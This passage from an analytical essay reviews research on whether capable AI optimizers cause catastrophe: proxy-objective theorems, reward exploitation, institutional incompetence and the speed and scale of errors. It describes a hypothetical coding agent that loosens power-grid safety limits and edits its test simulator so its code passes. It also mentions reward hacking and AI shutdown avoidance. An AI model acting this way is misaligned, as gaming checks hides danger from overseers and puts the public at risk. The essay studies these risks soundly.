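Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the best case that this cause fades with ability. Stories about proxies going wrong usually assume that programmers must give the machine a crude formula, but language models understand what people mean. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave the correct moral reasons. He also argues that a system trained on nearly all of human knowledge is much less likely to learn a silly goal than a simple agent trained on one game.

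Thorstad argues against the idea that AI will seize power, and he grants that some faulty goals will slip through. His test shows that a model can recognize an atrocity when someone describes it, but leaded gasoline looked like a better fuel rather than an atrocity. A model can also know what people want without pursuing it, and training rewards whatever scores well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback they receive.

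### A theorem about capable optimizers

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues the opposite. It proves that, under stated conditions, an AI that is good enough at pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective causes a catastrophe, while one that acts at random does not.

In the model, a designer has preferences among outcomes, scored from −1 to 1. The AI doesn't know these preferences. It maximizes a proxy that contains only some information about them, but it knows its environment and finds the plan with the highest expected proxy score. The proxy is *consequentialist*, meaning it scores outcomes and not the actions that led to them.

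They define catastrophe using two reference points:

- *Contemporary value* is the best expected result from a plan that someone picks without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained robot just falls over, so this is roughly the value of leaving the world as it is.
- *Primordial value* is the best expected result when a capable AI maximizes an objective that contains no information about the designer's preferences. Such an AI would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, so this value is close to zero.

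The designer sets a safety threshold somewhere between the two, and an expected result below it counts as catastrophic.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy reward increases when there are fewer outages and when its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. This puts the grid at risk of a huge blackout. An agent that typed at random couldn't cause this, because nobody would accept its code.

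Theorem 1 gives the least information about the designer's preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

- bits ≥ D(threshold, baseline) / attainability

The baseline is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. *Attainability* is the chance that a capable AI aiming at one particular outcome could bring it about, for whichever outcome is easiest. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

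- D(p, q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million:

- D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits
- 2.33 / 0.000001 ≈ 2.3 million bits

A simplified version of the proof explains the division. Suppose outcomes fall into a million groups and the world will allow only one group, but the designer can't tell which. By chance, the top-ranked outcome in a group would be safe 1 time in 100. The designer needs it to be safe half the time. That takes at least 2.33 bits of information per group, which the designer has to provide for all million groups.

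### How far the assumptions hold

2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. Marklund and colleagues consider the real requirement prohibitive, and they reach much larger numbers by supposing that specifying a single outcome may take terabytes. With one terabyte per outcome and the same attainability, the bound becomes roughly 500,000 terabytes.

That figure seems too high, because the designer only has to pick out some safe outcome, not describe one in full. If 1 outcome in 100 is safe, this takes about 7 bits. Terabytes would be necessary only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. They may be that rare among random sequences of camera images, but it is less clear that they are among the outcomes an AI could actually bring about.

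The most doubtful assumption is that rewards are independent, so that the AI can't use the value of one outcome to infer the value of any other. Human preferences for different outcomes are related. For example, someone who hears that a poisoned city is bad can infer that a poisoned village is bad too.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and in Theorem 2 they let the AI generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. The bound has the same form, but attainability now means reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that this changes little, since similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

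A great deal depends on that last step. Suppose that a group contains ten million similar outcomes, each attainable with a chance of one in a million. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, the chance that at least one is attainable is more than 99.99 percent, and the bound falls to 2.33 bits. The truth presumably lies somewhere between, and Marklund and colleagues leave fuller forms of generalization to later work. (A low bound doesn't prove that a safe objective is easy to write, only that this theorem doesn't rule it out.)

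The theorem also assumes full optimization, meaning that the AI knows its environment and chooses the plan that scores highest on its proxy, however strange that plan is. Developers usually stop training well before that point and then freeze the model, so it may not be maximizing anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues concede this and list the safety of frozen systems as an open question. They also assume that nobody corrects the objective once the AI has started, and suggest that continual correction might avoid the problem.

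Their follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), changes the reference points. *Baseline value* is now what happens if nobody deploys the AI, and *orthogonal value* is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. A result is catastrophic to degree η (eta) if:

- value ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In a small worked example, the baseline value is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree one half. A robot that knocks over a vase gets a result only slightly below the baseline.

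They explain the idea with the computer game Minecraft. If the blocks of a city that a player spent a long time building are randomly rearranged, the city is gone, but the result is still far better than what a malicious opponent would build, such as a city of giant spiders for a player who is terrified of them. Expert-made catastrophes are closer to the random arrangement. The Soviet planners did not set out to ruin the Aral Sea's fishing towns, but they undid much of what had made those towns livable.

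### Why a little optimization can be safe

Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited capability. However little information a designer can provide, there is a proxy that, optimized to the right degree, does better than the contemporary value. The proof assumes only that some uninformed plans can turn out better than others.

In their setup, optimization pressure λ (lambda) multiplies the starting chance of each plan by e^(λ × proxy score). Suppose that an AI starts with three kinds of plan:

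| Plan | Starting chance | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Freak | 1 in a million | 10 | −1 |

With no pressure the average true value is 0.10. At λ = 1 the AI picks good plans 23 percent of the time and freak plans 2 percent of the time, so the average rises to 0.21. At λ = 2 it picks a freak plan more than 99 percent of the time, and the average falls to almost −1. A developer who had seen the average improve up to λ = 1 would have had good reason to increase the pressure further.

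The theorem shows that a safe level exists, but not how to find it or how much benefit it brings. A company would also have to stop at that level while its competitors went further.

### Harm to the agent and harm to others

Almost any agent has a self-interested reason to avoid disasters that would destroy it or the things it needs, and greater ability helps it avoid them. When a disaster would harm only others, the agent needs some concern for them to have a reason to avoid it.

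Suppose that a plan gains an AI 1 unit and has a 1 percent chance of a disaster that costs other people 1,000:

- If the disaster also costs the AI 1,000, its own expected loss is 10, so it drops the plan even if it cares about nobody else.
- If the disaster costs the AI 10, its own expected loss is only 0.1, and it drops the plan only if it gives other people's losses at least 9 percent of their full weight.

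Human experts shared more of the risk than an AI would. Midgley got lead poisoning, and chemists needed the ozone layer as much as everyone else did. Lead poisoning, birth defects and famine do not harm computers. A blackout would harm an AI, so as long as people run the power stations and chip factories, it has a reason to keep enough of them working, but that is much weaker than a reason to keep everyone healthy.

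Fear of being shut down might also restrain an AI, but mainly where people could quickly trace the harm to it, and only if it expected to lose something. An agent whose task ends in an hour has little to lose from being shut down. Fear also can't prevent harm that an agent doesn't foresee. Bank executives who lost millions on their own shares had a strong reason to be careful, but they didn't foresee the losses.

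Thorstad gives a good reason to hope that AI won't be indifferent to people by default. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people and the rule of law. A model trained on human writing, by people who want it to behave well, may balance its goals in a similar way. But that balance would come from its training, and if training produced a bad balance, a more capable AI would only be better at acting on it.

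Carlsmith adds that an AI that doesn't seek power can still do a lot of harm, but that the harm is more easily limited by the power it already has. This is somewhat reassuring about reckless AI, but less so if companies and governments have already given it control of the power grid.

### Drift under pressure

An AI has no career to protect, doesn't get tired and needn't forget why a limit exists. After each shuttle flight, it could have recalculated the risk from the damaged seals, with no manager to please and no memory of having approved the last launch. It could plausibly be better than any human team at resisting the kind of drift that Vaughan described.

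The company or government that uses the AI would still be under pressure. If a company tries ten versions of a model and keeps the one that delays its projects least, standards fall even though no individual version lowered its standards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that organizations that don't prioritize gaining power are likely to lose influence to those that do, and that this may lead to catastrophe even if the AI is aligned.

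*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov, 2026) argues that writers on AI risk overestimate the competence of institutions. Most takeover scenarios assume a brilliant AI and a fairly competent civilization. A moderately superhuman AI could do as much damage if developers left out a safety technique because it raised costs by 2 percent, or if a minister ordered a lab to turn off its safety filters. One of Kendiukhov's examples is a bug at OpenAI that reversed the sign of a model's reward. Staff had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

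Kendiukhov picked these anecdotes because they are embarrassing, so they can't show how often AI companies blunder. But they do reveal an assumption in the argument from intelligence, which is based only on the AI's ability, even though Boeing failed despite having excellent engineers.

### Complexity

An AI that examined one combination per second could check every set of three parts in a 100-part system in less than two days, while an engineer would need decades. In existing machines, superhuman ability could prevent many of the accidents Perrow considered unavoidable.

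Superhuman AI would also make larger machines possible. A machine with ten times as many parts has about a thousand times as many combinations of three parts to check, so inspection has to improve much faster than construction. Some of the parts might themselves be AIs as complicated as the one inspecting them. A superhuman AI could choose simpler designs with more slack, as Leveson recommends, but slack costs money, and whoever pays for the system may not want it.

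### The effect of scale

The blog post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* argues that errors would continue. Even if they became much rarer, disasters might not. Suppose that people take 1,000 consequential actions a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. AI systems then cut the risk of each action tenfold but take a hundred times as many:

- people: 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 disasters a year
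- AI: 100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 disaster a year

Expected disasters rise tenfold, although the AI is ten times safer at everything it does.

The conclusion fails if risk falls faster than activity grows, as in commercial aviation, where the danger to each passenger has fallen much faster than the number of passengers has grown. It also fails if the AI's actions replace human ones instead of adding to them, or if many of the actions prevent other disasters, as better drug tests would. If people stop to fix the cause after the first disaster, later actions become safer and the multiplication overestimates the total.

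Shared flaws leave the average unchanged but make it misleading. There might be a 1 percent chance that every copy has the same flaw, which then causes 100 disasters in a year, instead of a separate 1 in 100,000 risk for each action. The expected number of disasters is still one, but in 99 cases out of 100 none happen, and the clean record would look like proof of safety.

### Speed and time for correction

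Speed can make up for poor foresight. One commenter on pinball points out that the hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, yet simple control systems hold it in place because they react quickly. An AI that noticed trouble at once could often stop it before a human operator had read the first alarm.

Correcting mistakes after they cause harm works only if the harm shows up quickly. Suppose a new chemical's harm takes 20 years to appear. If sales grow steadily over that time, people will have had the equivalent of 10 years of full use before anyone knows. If an AI helps the maker reach full sales in 2 years, they will have had the equivalent of 19, which nearly doubles the damage from that product. The number of products matters more, because an AI that invents ten such chemicals in the time people take to invent one could have all ten in use before the first shows any harm.

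Some of Kendiukhov's commenters still expect mistakes to be correctable. One thinks incompetence would probably cause a disaster that halts AI development by wrecking chip factories or research labs but leaves survivors. Another hopes a severe near miss would make organizations more careful, though NASA's record after Challenger suggests that such care can wear off.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the steps from a first failure to a permanent one. The harm has to spread, intervention has to fail, and recovery has to fail, and evidence for one step isn't evidence for the others. Failures could spread further if essential institutions depended on the same models. But people live in many places and can adapt, so even a very large disaster would not necessarily cause extinction. A fault in superhuman AI could easily repeat the history of leaded gasoline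 at greater speed, but showing that the harm would be irreversible requires a further argument.
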